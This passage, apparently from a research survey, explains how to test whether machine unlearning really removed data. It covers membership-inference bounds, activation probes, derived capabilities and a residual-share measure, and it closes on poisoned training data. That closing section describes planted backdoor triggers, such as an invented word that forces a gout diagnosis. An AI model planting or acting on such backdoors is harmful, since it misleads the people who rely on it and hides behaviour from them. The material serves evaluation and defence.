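Suppose the hospital trains 100 original models with different seeds and runs the unlearning method once on each. It also trains 100 models on the retain set. It then records one number for patient 17's letter from each unlearned and each retrained model, such as how strongly the model favours the correct diagnosis over the alternatives. The retrained models average 0 and the unlearned models 1.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap, but only 2 of the 100 retrained models have values above 2, compared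 with 31 of the 100 unlearned models.

These counts give a lower limit for ε in the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Let S be the set of models with a value above 2. If δ is negligible, the first inequality requires 0.31 ≤ e^ε · 0.02, so

ε ≥ ln(0.31/0.02) ≈ 2.7.

The evaluator repeats this with other thresholds and with the second inequality, and keeps the largest result. That result is only a lower limit, because an untested property might separate the two groups better.

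The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition estimated ε in this way for each forget example, converted it into a score that fell as ε rose, and averaged the scores. They then marked down methods that had lost accuracy.

Such estimates are rough. If 2 of 100 retrained models exceed the threshold, the true share could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. For 31 of 100, the range is 22% to 41%. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives an ε as low as 1.1 or as high as 5.1. Trying many thresholds on the same models also tends to exaggerate ε, so the hospital should choose the threshold on some models and measure ε on others.

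Two later methods use the same two groups of models. U-LiRA, by Hayes and colleagues, fits a bell curve to each group's values and checks which curve makes a new model's value more likely. In the example, a value of 2 is about 6.5 times as likely under the curve for unlearned models, so the evaluator would guess that the model is unlearned. The more often such guesses are right, the more the unlearned models differ from retrained ones.

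Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of margins. A margin is how much more strongly a classifier favours the correct class than all the others together. KLoM measures how much the distribution of margins for one example differs between the two groups, and 0 means no difference. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, KLoM is half the square of the distance, in standard deviations, between their averages. If the hospital's values were margins, KLoM would be 1.5²/2, or about 1.1.

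All three methods reduce each model to one number per example. Two groups of models could match on that number and still differ in how they answer other questions about the letter.

### How averages hide exposed letters

Suppose nobody can distinguish the unlearned models from the retrained ones on 190 of the 200 letters, but anyone can on the other ten. The average AUC is then (190 × 0.5 + 10 × 1)/200 = 0.525, which is close to the 0.5 that guessing would give, even though ten patients are completely exposed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting what share of unlearned examples a test detects when it raises false alarms only 1% of the time. Guessing would detect 1%, while in this case a test would detect about 6%. But if the hospital tested only 20 randomly chosen letters, it would have a one-in-three chance of missing all ten exposed letters.

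Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, criticize most evaluations for averaging over examples and for sampling them at random. Models memorize some examples much more strongly than others, and a small random sample consists mostly of weakly memorized, and so safer, ones. U-LiRA tests examples one by one, but it also chooses them at random. In their framework, RULI, the evaluator picks examples that are likely to be vulnerable.

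RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA treats as similar. In the privacy test, an attacker guesses whether the hospital unlearned a given letter or never trained on it. The attacker knows how the hospital trains and unlearns, and can train similar models to practice on, but can query only the final unlearned model. In the efficacy test, an honest developer who has both unlearned and retrained models guesses which kind produced an output for the letter.

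A method can pass the privacy test but fail the efficacy test. For example, it might damage the model so badly that all its medical answers are equally poor. An attacker then can't distinguish withdrawn letters from letters the model never saw, but the developer can easily tell the damaged model from a retrained one.

When Naderloui and colleagues tested an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the attack detected at least 20% of the targeted images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected up to 54% of the seven-word sequences from Wikipedia articles that a small GPT-2 model had unlearned. If the detection rate is 54%, the false-alarm rate is 1% and δ is negligible, at least one example must have an ε of at least ln 54, or about 4.0.

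These figures apply to examples that the researchers selected as vulnerable, so they don't show how exposed a typical letter is. They still matter because every patient has the same claim to deletion, including the one with a rare disease whose letter the model memorized best. The differences also can't come from the training seed alone, because the test is calibrated on many models. But, as with privacy leakage, an attacker can succeed because the letter looks either too familiar or too unfamiliar. Both reveal that the hospital once trained on the letter, but only the first is a sign of incomplete removal.

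### Tests that look for any difference

The evaluator in the first example had to choose a threshold. The tests in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* search for the most revealing difference between two groups instead. One of them uses the hockey-stick divergence,

HS_γ = the largest value of P(S) − γ · Q(S) over all sets S,

where P(S) and Q(S) are the shares of unlearned and retrained models in S. With γ = e^ε, this is the smallest δ for which the first inequality in the definition of unlearning holds. For ε = 1, the set of models with values above 2 gives 0.31 − 2.72 × 0.02 ≈ 0.26. The unlearning method would therefore need a δ of at least 0.26, far too large for a meaningful guarantee.

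To find a good S, the evaluator uses half of the data to estimate how many times more likely each possible value is among unlearned models than among retrained ones. The estimate uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. S contains every value whose estimated ratio is at least γ. The evaluator then measures the two shares on the other half of the data. Finally, the evaluator shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times to see how large a divergence chance alone would produce.

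The researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the probability of detecting any fixed difference approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Given enough models, the test will therefore reject every method that isn't exact, however small the error. They point out that such a test can even reject successful unlearning, because it can't distinguish a failure to forget from harmless variation that the unlearning algorithm introduces. A rejection shows that the difference exceeds the variation among models retrained with one fixed procedure, but not that the forget set caused the difference.

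For this reason, the researchers propose a relative test, which checks whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. A harmless side effect of the unlearning method then no longer causes a failure, as long as the unlearned models have moved most of the way towards the retrained ones.

"Closer to retrained" is a low standard, though. In the earlier example, where the original model scored 90 and retrained models averaged 15, an unlearned model that scores 50 is closer to the retrained ones but has kept 47% of the measured effect of the forget set. This fraction, (50 − 15)/(90 − 15), is the residual share. A badly damaged model can also pass if it is far from both groups but slightly further from the original. The hospital should therefore report both distances and the distance between two groups of its own retrained models.

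### Comparing activations

The comparisons so far use only outputs, but anyone who can download a model can also inspect its activations. Two models can have identical outputs but different activations. Suppose the last layer of a classifier uses only the first two of three activations. The third could be 5 for every forget image and 0 for all other images, and the outputs would be the same as if it were always 0.

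Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared the activations of unlearned models with those of several retrained models. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and used seven methods to unlearn one of the dataset's ten classes. As a reference, they retrained ten networks without that class. This took less than one hour on a single A100 processor, so computing time is not an obstacle at this scale.

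They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The evaluator records how similar a model's activations are for every pair of images, then compares these patterns between two models. A value of 1 means the patterns match. CKA works even if two networks represent the same information with different units, as independently trained networks usually do.

The ten retrained models form 45 pairs, and the similarities within these pairs show how much retrained models vary. The researchers resampled the ten models 10,000 times, computed a range each time, and counted a difference as detected if the unlearned model fell outside at least 95% of the ranges. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a check, passed on five of the six measures and gave an unclear result on the sixth. All seven unlearned models failed on all six measures, except that the POUR-P method gave unclear results on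 the two measures for retained images.

| Model | Forget images classified correctly | CKA, forget images | CKA, retained images | Probe accuracy, forget images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.58 | 0.92 | 98% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.78–0.84 | 0.91–0.94 | 45% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 46% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 0.79 | 75% |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 70% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 83% |
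| UNSIR | 0% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 54% |

The differences clearly exceed the retraining spread in this experiment, but they don't necessarily show influence of the forget set. The original model, which has all of that influence, has a CKA of 0.58 on the forget images. SCRUB, Amnesiac and UNSIR score lower, so they moved the activations further from the retrained models than they were at the start, which leftover influence alone can't explain. UNSIR also classifies only 28% of the retained images correctly, so its low CKA mostly reflects damage to the model.

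The last column is better evidence of influence. A probe is a small model that learns to read information from another model's activations. The probe here is a new last layer, which Yong and colleagues trained on all ten classes, including the forgotten one, while keeping the rest of each network frozen. With the retrained network, this layer recognized 45% of the forget images, because features learned from other classes also help identify them. With SSD it recognized 70%, which gives a residual share of (70 − 45)/(98 − 45), or about 47%. The share is about 72% for POUR-P and about 2% for SCRUB.

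The two measures therefore disagree about which method worked best. POUR-P has one of the highest CKA scores and the worst probe result, while SCRUB matches the retrained network on the probe and fails on CKA. A developer could make either method look good by choosing which measure to report. The probe results also need their own retraining spread, because the researchers give the accuracy for only one retrained network. A change of seed is unlikely to produce a gap of 25 points or more, but it could easily produce SCRUB's one-point gap.

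The retraining spread may also be unusually narrow here. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, a related image collection, so the ten references had more in common than ten networks with random starting weights. Repeats of the experiment with larger datasets and other networks showed similar patterns, but each used only one reference. The experiments also removed whole classes, whereas the hospital wants to remove 200 letters that resemble the others and probably leave a much smaller trace.

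### Reading answers from the inner layers of language models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a signal in the activations raises all the scores by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the signal can't be seen in the output. The paper proves that the output contains at most c² · V of information about a secret, where V is the variance of the signal and c measures how unevenly the last layer passes it on to different tokens. The amount of information in the activations doesn't depend on the last layer. The theorem shows that a model could hide a secret in this way, and the paper uses probes to test whether real models do.

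For each layer, they trained a probe, which is a new output layer that starts as a copy of the model's own and reads that layer's activations. They trained it on 80% of the questions about the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. Unlike the probe for image classes, this one can write whole answers. When asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. For most methods they tested on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, some inner layers revealed more about the forget set than the output did.

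The type of probe affects the result. RMU, a method that shifts a model's activations on the forget set, looked robust in earlier work that used simple probes, which only chose between given answers. When the probe had to write the answers to the hazardous biology questions, RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results for a retrained model, so nobody knows whether these probes recover more than they would from a model that never saw the forget set. A retrained model can still answer some of MUSE's questions about the removed news articles, so a probe would presumably recover some answers from it too. For TOFU, the researchers split the probe's training and test data by question rather than by author, so the probe probably learned facts about most authors in training that it could use in the test. Training probes in the same way on several retrained models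 would show how much of the recovered information comes from these other sources. Without that comparison, the study shows that a model's activations can contain information missing from its output, but not how much of the forget set's influence remains.

The missing reference also makes it hard to judge their proposed remedy, PARS, which trains the model to resist the probes while it unlearns. Their membership inference score is lower when the model assigns lower probability to the forgotten text, and they count lower as better. On TOFU, the original model scores −1.8, four other methods score between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scores −104.6. There is no reason for a model never trained on these biographies to assign them such low probability. PARS has therefore probably moved the model far past the retrained reference, and an attacker could use that to identify the forgotten texts.

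### When exact deletion goes unnoticed

Tests can also miss a real deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers with one chosen image left out, so they knew the deletion was exact. They used 502 models in total, trained on photographs of pets or aircraft. In the pet experiment, each retrained model lacked one of 100 images and served as a control for the other 99. A test had to detect the missing image while raising false alarms on at most 5% of the models trained on it.

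The test missed many exact deletions. It did not detect the deletion of one cocker spaniel photograph when limited to the 36 directions of the activations that the classifier's last layer uses, but it did when it could use 256 directions. It did not detect the deletion of a bulldog photograph however many directions it used. In total, the test detected 7.8% of the deletions only when it could use directions beyond those that the last layer uses.

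The 7.8% figure is weak evidence because there was only one model trained without each image. The researchers tried ten sizes and allowed up to 5% false alarms at each, so a model that had trained on an image could easily trigger the test at one of them, and chance could explain much of the 7.8%. The missed deletions are more informative. They may occur because one photograph among 3,680 changes a classifier less than the seed does.

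A smaller experiment shows how the choice of measurement can hide a deletion. Luo and colleagues trained a model to generate combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, each of which occurred once in the training data. They then retrained it without one combination, such as the red circle, and drew 1,020 samples. Each remaining combination should appear about four times. The expected number of red samples falls only from 64 to about 60, which is less than the random variation of about 8, so an evaluator who counts only colours would probably miss the deletion. Counting combinations would show no red circles, which would happen less than 2% of the time if red circles were still in the training data.

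They counted a deletion as covered if the test detected it at least 90% of the time and mistook any other deletion for it at most 5% of the time. With separate counts of colours and shapes, the test covered none of the 256 possible deletions. With counts of combinations from the same samples, it covered all of them. Averaging before looking for combinations loses the information about them. The hospital could make the same mistake by averaging a model's activations over all letters before comparing models.

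Luo and colleagues also derive how many measurements an evaluator needs. Suppose a test gives each of n possible deletions its own score, a weighted sum of the same measurements, and any other deletion may raise that score by at most a fraction ρ of what the right one does. The number r of independent measurements must then satisfy

r ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

An evaluator needs at least 67 independent measurements to tell apart the deletions of each of the hospital's 200 letters with ρ = 10%, and at least 197 with ρ = 1%. The formula gives only a minimum for tests of this type, so a test with enough measurements can still fail. In the experiment with colours and shapes, the separate counts provide only 30 independent measurements for 256 deletions. The formula gives a ρ of at least 17% in this case, but the actual value was 77.5%. With counts of combinations, ρ was 0.4%.

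Approximate methods did poorly on the same task even when the evaluator counted combinations. Gradient ascent almost eliminated the requested combination but also distorted the probabilities of the others. For every requested combination, the test misidentified at least one other deletion as the requested one more than 5% of the time, so gradient ascent covered none of them. In the main comparison, the best approximate method covered about 17% of the 256 deletions. Five configurations covered all 256 after 800 training steps, which is as many steps as retraining from scratch takes.

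Partial deletion is harder to recognize. Luo and colleagues considered 16 records and all 120 ways to delete two of them. For each pair, they looked for a score that responds to any other deletion at most 25% as strongly as to the right one. Such a score existed for all 120 pairs when the other deletions involved entirely different records, but for none when the comparison included deletions of only one of the two requested records. Even the best possible score then responded 43% as strongly to some wrong deletion as to the right one. A test that distinguishes the hospital's original models from models retrained without the 200 letters could therefore also accept a model that has forgotten only 150 of them. To rule this out, the hospital would have to include models retrained without just those 150 in its comparison.

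## Testing for capabilities derived from the forgotten data

The comparisons so far test models on the contents of the forget set, such as the 200 letters, the invented authors or the removed class of images. But a model may also have gained derived capabilities from the forget set, meaning abilities or habits that show on tasks outside it. Yoon and colleagues include among these skill at solving a particular kind of problem, writing styles and ways of using tools.

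In their main case, a developer collects step-by-step mathematics solutions, known as reasoning traces, that another company's language model wrote. The company's terms forbid using them to train a competing model, but the developer does so anyway, and its model gets better at mathematics. The company then demands that the developer unlearn the traces.

Suppose the developer's models achieve these scores, in percent:

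| Test | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing traces from their first half | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| New mathematics problems | 62 | 48 | 59 |
| Reading comprehension | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The first row measures memorized text, where the unlearned model matches the retrained one. The traces made no difference to reading comprehension, so that test measures general usefulness. On these two tests alone, the unlearning would look nearly perfect. The new mathematics problems measure the derived capability, and on them the unlearned model is much closer to the original than to the retrained model.

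Mathematics counts as a derived capability here only because the original and retrained models score differently on it. If the retain set held enough other worked solutions for retrained models to score 62% too, the traces would have had no measurable effect on the score, and the unlearned model should keep its full mathematical ability.

### What a model learns from worked solutions

A model can learn much more from another model's traces than from its final answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) studies ways to prevent this kind of training when it is unauthorized. The researchers trained small models on a larger model's complete traces, on traces rewritten to be less useful for training, or on final answers alone. The table gives the percentage of problems each small model then solved.

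| Small model | Problems | Complete traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3B | GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama 1B | MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3B | MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The effect also depends on the model. On the MATH problems, using complete traces instead of answers alone made a difference of 34 points for Qwen but less than 2 points for the smallest Llama.

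These differences don't show how much the traces added to each model's ability. A model trained on bare answers learns to skip its working, which may leave it worse at mathematics than it was before. To support an unlearning claim, the models should be compared with one that had the same training but without any of the larger model's output, and the table does not include such a model.

Part of the benefit may also come from the habit of writing out the steps, which a retrained model might do too if asked. An evaluator can check by giving all models the same instruction to show their working. The habit still counts as a derived capability, but a developer who knows that the traces mainly taught a habit will interpret the scores differently.

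### From a suspected ability to a score

The evaluator begins by listing the capabilities the model plausibly learned from the forget set. From the traces, it may have learned to solve algebra and geometry problems and to check results before answering. If most of the hospital's 200 letters came from one specialist clinic, it may have learned to suggest rare diagnoses from a list of symptoms.

The evaluator then writes tasks that require these abilities but share no questions with the forget set. Changing the numbers in an old problem is not enough, because a model could reuse a memorized solution. Yoon and colleagues ask for mathematics problems from outside the distribution of the traces, so some problems should have a different structure or come from other areas of mathematics.

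Next, the original and retrained models take the test. If their scores don't clearly differ, the test can't show whether unlearning removed anything, although it can still show whether unlearning did damage. If they do differ, the evaluator tests the unlearned model and calculates the residual share, as in the earlier comparisons:

residual share = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

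In the example, the residual share is (59 − 48)/(62 − 48) = 11/14, or about 79%. The traces had added 14 points, and unlearning removed only three. A residual share of 0% means the unlearned model matches the reference on this ability, and 100% means unlearning had no measurable effect on it.

Whether the model's three-point loss in mathematics is a good result depends on how much of that ability came from the forgotten data, which the original and unlearned models' scores alone cannot show. A paper that used mathematics as a test of usefulness would describe the same result as a success because the loss is small.

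### What can go wrong with the residual share

A negative residual share means that the unlearned model does worse than the retrained one. A score of 41% on the mathematics problems would give −7/14, or −50%, and a model that refused every problem would get −343%. Neither result is better than 0%, because the unlearning method has either removed ability that the model would have had without the traces or damaged the model in general.

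Damage can also produce a perfect score by accident. Suppose an unlearned model keeps everything it learned from the traces but is so unreliable that it loses 14 points on every test. It scores 48% in mathematics, and its residual share is zero. The damage would show on the reading test, where the model would score 61% instead of 75%. Averaging over several abilities can also give a misleading zero, so the evaluator should report each ability separately, because 50% on one and −50% on another average to zero.

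The formula becomes unstable when the original and retrained scores are close. If they are 50% and 48%, an unlearned score of 49% gives a residual share of 50%, a score of 51% gives 150%, and a score of 47% gives −50%. With 1,000 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so none of these shares is reliable. The evaluator should then report the three scores and leave out the residual share. For the share to be usable, the gap between the original and retrained scores also has to be clearly larger than the retraining spread.

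Even a large gap leaves considerable uncertainty. With 1,000 problems, each score in the example has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the residual share is approximately

(1.6/14) × √(1 + 0.79² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.15.

The 95% range is therefore about 50% to 108%. The true range is probably narrower, because all three models answer the same problems and some of the errors cancel, but variation between training runs would widen it again.

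The terms under the square root belong to the unlearned, original and retrained scores, in that order. The retrained score matters least here. If retrained models ranged from 46.5% to 49.3%, as in the earlier example, the residual share would change only from 81% to 76%. Two points more or less on the unlearned score would change the share by 14 percentage points. For a method that works well, with a residual share near zero, the retrained score matters as much as the unlearned one, and the original score hardly matters.

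Someone who chooses the tasks after seeing the results can make the residual share look much lower or higher than it is. Suppose a developer writes ten tests like this one, the true residual share is 79% on all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 15 points. On average, the developer could report about 56% by picking the lowest estimate, and a critic could report about 102% by picking the highest. The evaluator should therefore fix the tasks before running them on the unlearned model. It is legitimate to choose tasks because the original and retrained models differ on them, but part of a gap chosen for its size is usually due to chance, so it is safer to choose the tasks with one set of problems and calculate the residual share with another.

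Training on the forget set can also make a model worse. If the original scores 45% and retrained models score 48%, an unlearned score of 46% gives (46 − 48)/(45 − 48), so about two thirds of the harm remains. The same calculation works for behaviours that an attacker planted.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also contain derived knowledge, such as a fact that follows from other facts it has learned. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts these two facts can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child (the paper's rules ignore stepchildren).

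In the paper's terms, a model has deeply unlearned a fact if nobody can use a fixed list of rules to deduce it from what the model still knows. In the example, the model would have to lose the target fact and at least one of the other two. A minimal set contains just enough facts that losing them all meets this definition, and recall is the share of that set that the method removed. If there are several minimal sets, the evaluator uses the one that the method came closest to removing completely. A method that removed only the target fact in the example would have a recall of 50%. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside the chosen set that the model still knows.

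Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They fine-tuned four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts. They then tried four methods for removing 55 of the relationships, one at a time. No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy with any model.

When recall reached at least 80%, gradient ascent, NPO and a third method called task vectors kept between 41% and 77% of the other facts. "Who's Harry Potter" kept 21% at most. Even in the best result, gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model lost roughly 160 of the 700 facts to forget one. The same method could remove only the target fact without losing many others. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, which resemble the target more than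 birthplaces and jobs do.

This is a demanding test of secrecy, but removing influence can be a different goal. If the forget set contains only the statement about Camila's child, a retrained model still learns the other two facts, so the unlearned model should know them too. Under the retraining definition, a method with perfect recall in this case has removed too much.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models make the deduction themselves, because recall depends on which facts a model still knows and what follows from those facts under the rules. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the other 699 facts and ask it who Camila's child is. If models trained this way answered correctly 30% of the time, 30% would be the target for unlearning. Wu and colleagues did not train this reference because they were testing for a different goal.

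Anyone who wants to make a fact impossible to deduce has to decide which related facts to delete as well. Yoon and colleagues consider this a question of policy. They ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop outputting that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

### Facts that no document contains

Deducing a fact from two clear statements is the simple case. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether language models can infer a fact from thousands of weak hints, none of which states it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by codes, such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place, so no single statement revealed much about that place's location.

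When the researchers asked which cities the codes stood for (City 50337, for example, was Paris), ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

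Other experiments used coins, arithmetic functions and hidden true-or-false values. In the coin experiment, the researchers trained models on individual tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were not good at naming the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

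The ability was unreliable. Results depended on the wording of the question, and the models often failed to describe more complicated functions. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous knowledge, which would be far more complex. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

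These results matter for unlearning in two ways. First, the hints may be in the retain set. Suppose a developer's training data contain the distances and one document stating that City 50337 is Paris, and the developer has to remove that document. A model retrained without it would still name Paris about half the time. An unlearned model that does the same has lost the document's influence, whereas one that never names Paris is further from the retrained model.

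Second, the hints may be in the forget set. If the developer has to remove the distances, an evaluator might ask the unlearned model for them and find that it can no longer give them. The model could still identify City 50337 as Paris, and a search of its answers for deleted text would miss this because none of the deleted documents states that fact. A model could likewise have learned from the 200 hospital letters that one ward had an infection outbreak, even though each letter describes only one patient. When evaluators list what a model may have learned from a forget set, they should therefore include conclusions that could be drawn from the documents together.

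### Stress tests with related text

Writing such a list by hand is difficult, and Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) automate part of the work in *The Erasure Illusion*. They briefly train a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and look for sentences that become more probable, reasoning that the model must have learned something about them from the forget set. They repeatedly rephrase these sentences to make their activations less similar to those of the forget set, and keep about 100 that are fluent and still become more probable after this training. The resulting test set contains material that the model learns from the forget set even though it does not appear there.

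They tried this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments, and biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. They unlearned each set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, and applied seven measures of forgetting to each of the 18 resulting models. A measure counted as inconsistent if its averages for the forget set and the related sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 61.1% of the 126 cases, and no measure was consistent for all 18 models.

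In 68 of the 77 inconsistent cases, the related sentences seemed less forgotten than the forget set, and in the other nine they seemed more forgotten. The measures were inconsistent more often for the novel (38 of 42 cases) than for the biology texts (22 of 42) or the comments (17 of 42).

Jia and colleagues conclude that current measures often overestimate how much a model has forgotten. They explicitly aim to test whether a model has lost all knowledge that someone could derive from the forget set, rather than whether it is equivalent to a retrained model. Their results leave the main question about influence removal open, because they tested no retrained model. A model that had never seen the novel might also assign fairly high probability to some of the related sentences, because it had learned from other fantasy novels.

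In their opening experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one of the novels. A membership inference test still flagged the fan fiction as likely training data, especially the sentences least similar to the novel. But only the novel was supposed to be forgotten. A model retrained without it would still have trained on the fan fiction, so successful removal should produce roughly the same result.

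Jia and colleagues left out comparisons with a retrained model because full retraining is too expensive for large language models. But they made the original models for the novel and the comments by fine-tuning ready-made ones, so they could have produced references by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. With such a reference, their method would work well for the first two steps of a test for derived capabilities. It requires only the original model and the forget set, so an evaluator can settle on the sentences before seeing an unlearned model.

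### Unlearning that is supposed to preserve reasoning

Many language models now write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers who study unlearning in these models usually try to preserve the ability to reason. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) set out to remove hazardous knowledge from both the trace and the answer without weakening the model's reasoning.

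In the paper that introduced R²MU, existing methods failed either to remove hazardous knowledge from reasoning traces or to preserve the model's ability to reason. After unlearning with RMU, an 8-billion-parameter model gave few correct answers to the hazardous questions in WMDP, but another language model judged that 19.7% of its traces still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the correct answer. Unlearning with NPO reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero on three difficult tests of mathematics and science. R²MU pushes the activations for hazardous reasoning steps towards random values and also trains the model on worked mathematics problems to preserve its reasoning.

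This aim is compatible with influence removal when the model learned to reason from other data. A model retrained without the hazardous biology texts would probably be just as good at mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support this, since they showed no clear loss in other subjects. Preserving an unlearned model's reasoning then keeps it closer to the retrained model than it would be if it could no longer do mathematics.

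Removing the influence of the forget set conflicts with preserving reasoning when the forget set is the source of that reasoning. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes the part of R²MU that preserves reasoning as keeping the model's activations on mathematical reasoning close to those of the original model. If the developer who used the other company's traces applied a method like R²MU, this part would protect the improvement that the developer has to remove. The better it worked, the closer the residual share would be to 100%.

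Many real forget sets would fall in between. The hospital's 200 letters contain facts about patients, but they may also contain careful diagnostic reasoning that improved the model a little. To find out how much of the model's reasoning to preserve, the hospital has to test the retrained models on new cases.

Maccoby and Wang tested reasoning models on R-TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors that adds reasoning traces to the questions and answers. With R²MU, the reasoning collapsed into repetition or nonsense on 95% to 100% of the questions about forgotten authors, and often never reached an answer. Retraining a model without these authors would not cause this, so here too, an unlearned model must reason coherently to match the reference.

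Their own system checks each sentence of a trace for forgotten information. When it finds some, it cuts the trace there and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. They report that the model then gave a coherent refusal to every question about the forgotten authors, with no invented answers. They also state that the system leaves the parameters unchanged and is not deletion, so it is a form of output suppression.

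Other researchers try to remove an ability completely. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes trying to make a model forget how to program while keeping its mathematical ability. The forget data were 1,009 solutions the model had written itself, and afterwards the model solved none of the tasks on one programming test. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) report that one of their methods cut performance on a chosen skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10% in most of their tests. The method needs no training and works by detecting when a question calls for the unwanted skill.

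Neither result is evidence about the influence of particular training data, because a model retrained without some of its programming examples could probably still program.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have published

Yoon and colleagues present the unauthorized traces as a thought experiment. No published study appears to have unlearned reasoning traces from a model and compared the result with a model retrained without them, so it is unknown whether a residual share of 79% would be typical, high or low.

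The closest work covers parts of the problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares models that have unlearned an ability with "gold standard" models trained on filtered data, which is the right kind of reference. But the abilities it tests come from Korean and English text or from arithmetic exercises, not from another model's reasoning. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) adapts the split training by Bourtoule and colleagues to models that learn from other models, so that a request to delete data from the teacher or the student requires retraining only part of the student. Its student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to possible answers, and the method helps only developers who use this split training from the start.

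The missing experiment would not need a large model. Researchers could fine-tune a small ready-made model on ordinary data plus another model's traces, and fine-tune a separate copy on the ordinary data alone as a reference, using several seeds for each. The results for Qwen suggest that a model with 1.5 billion parameters might gain enough from the traces to produce a measurable gap between the two. The researchers would have to confirm that gap on new problems before unlearning anything. They should also include other worked solutions in the ordinary data, so that the reference learns to show its working and the gap reflects more than a habit of writing out steps.

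## Poisoned training data as a test with a known effect

To run the missing experiment on reasoning traces, an evaluator would first have to find out what the traces had taught the model. Poisoned data consists of training examples planted to change a model's behaviour. It avoids most of this work because an evaluator who plants the examples knows which ones belong in the forget set and which behaviour to look for. Yoon and colleagues treat this behaviour as a derived capability and recommend measuring it directly.

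Suppose the hospital adds 100 invented letters to its training data, each containing the nonsense word "velmora" and ending with a diagnosis of gout. The hospital then tests its models on new letters that contain the word but describe other illnesses. The original model diagnoses gout in 95% of them, and retrained models do so in 3%, which is their ordinary error rate. If the unlearned model still diagnoses gout in 60%, the residual share is (60 − 3)/(95 − 3), or about 62%.

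### Four kinds of poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (ICLR 2025), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of poison in training data. Indiscriminate poison lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poison makes it misclassify one specific test image. Backdoor poison makes it respond wrongly to a trigger, in this case the word "Disney" in film reviews. Gaussian poison is random noise that hardly affects the model's behaviour but leaves a measurable trace.

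They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on 25,000 film reviews. In the main experiments, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the images were poisoned. Every unlearning method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training computation, or ten passes through the data for the classifier and one for GPT-2.

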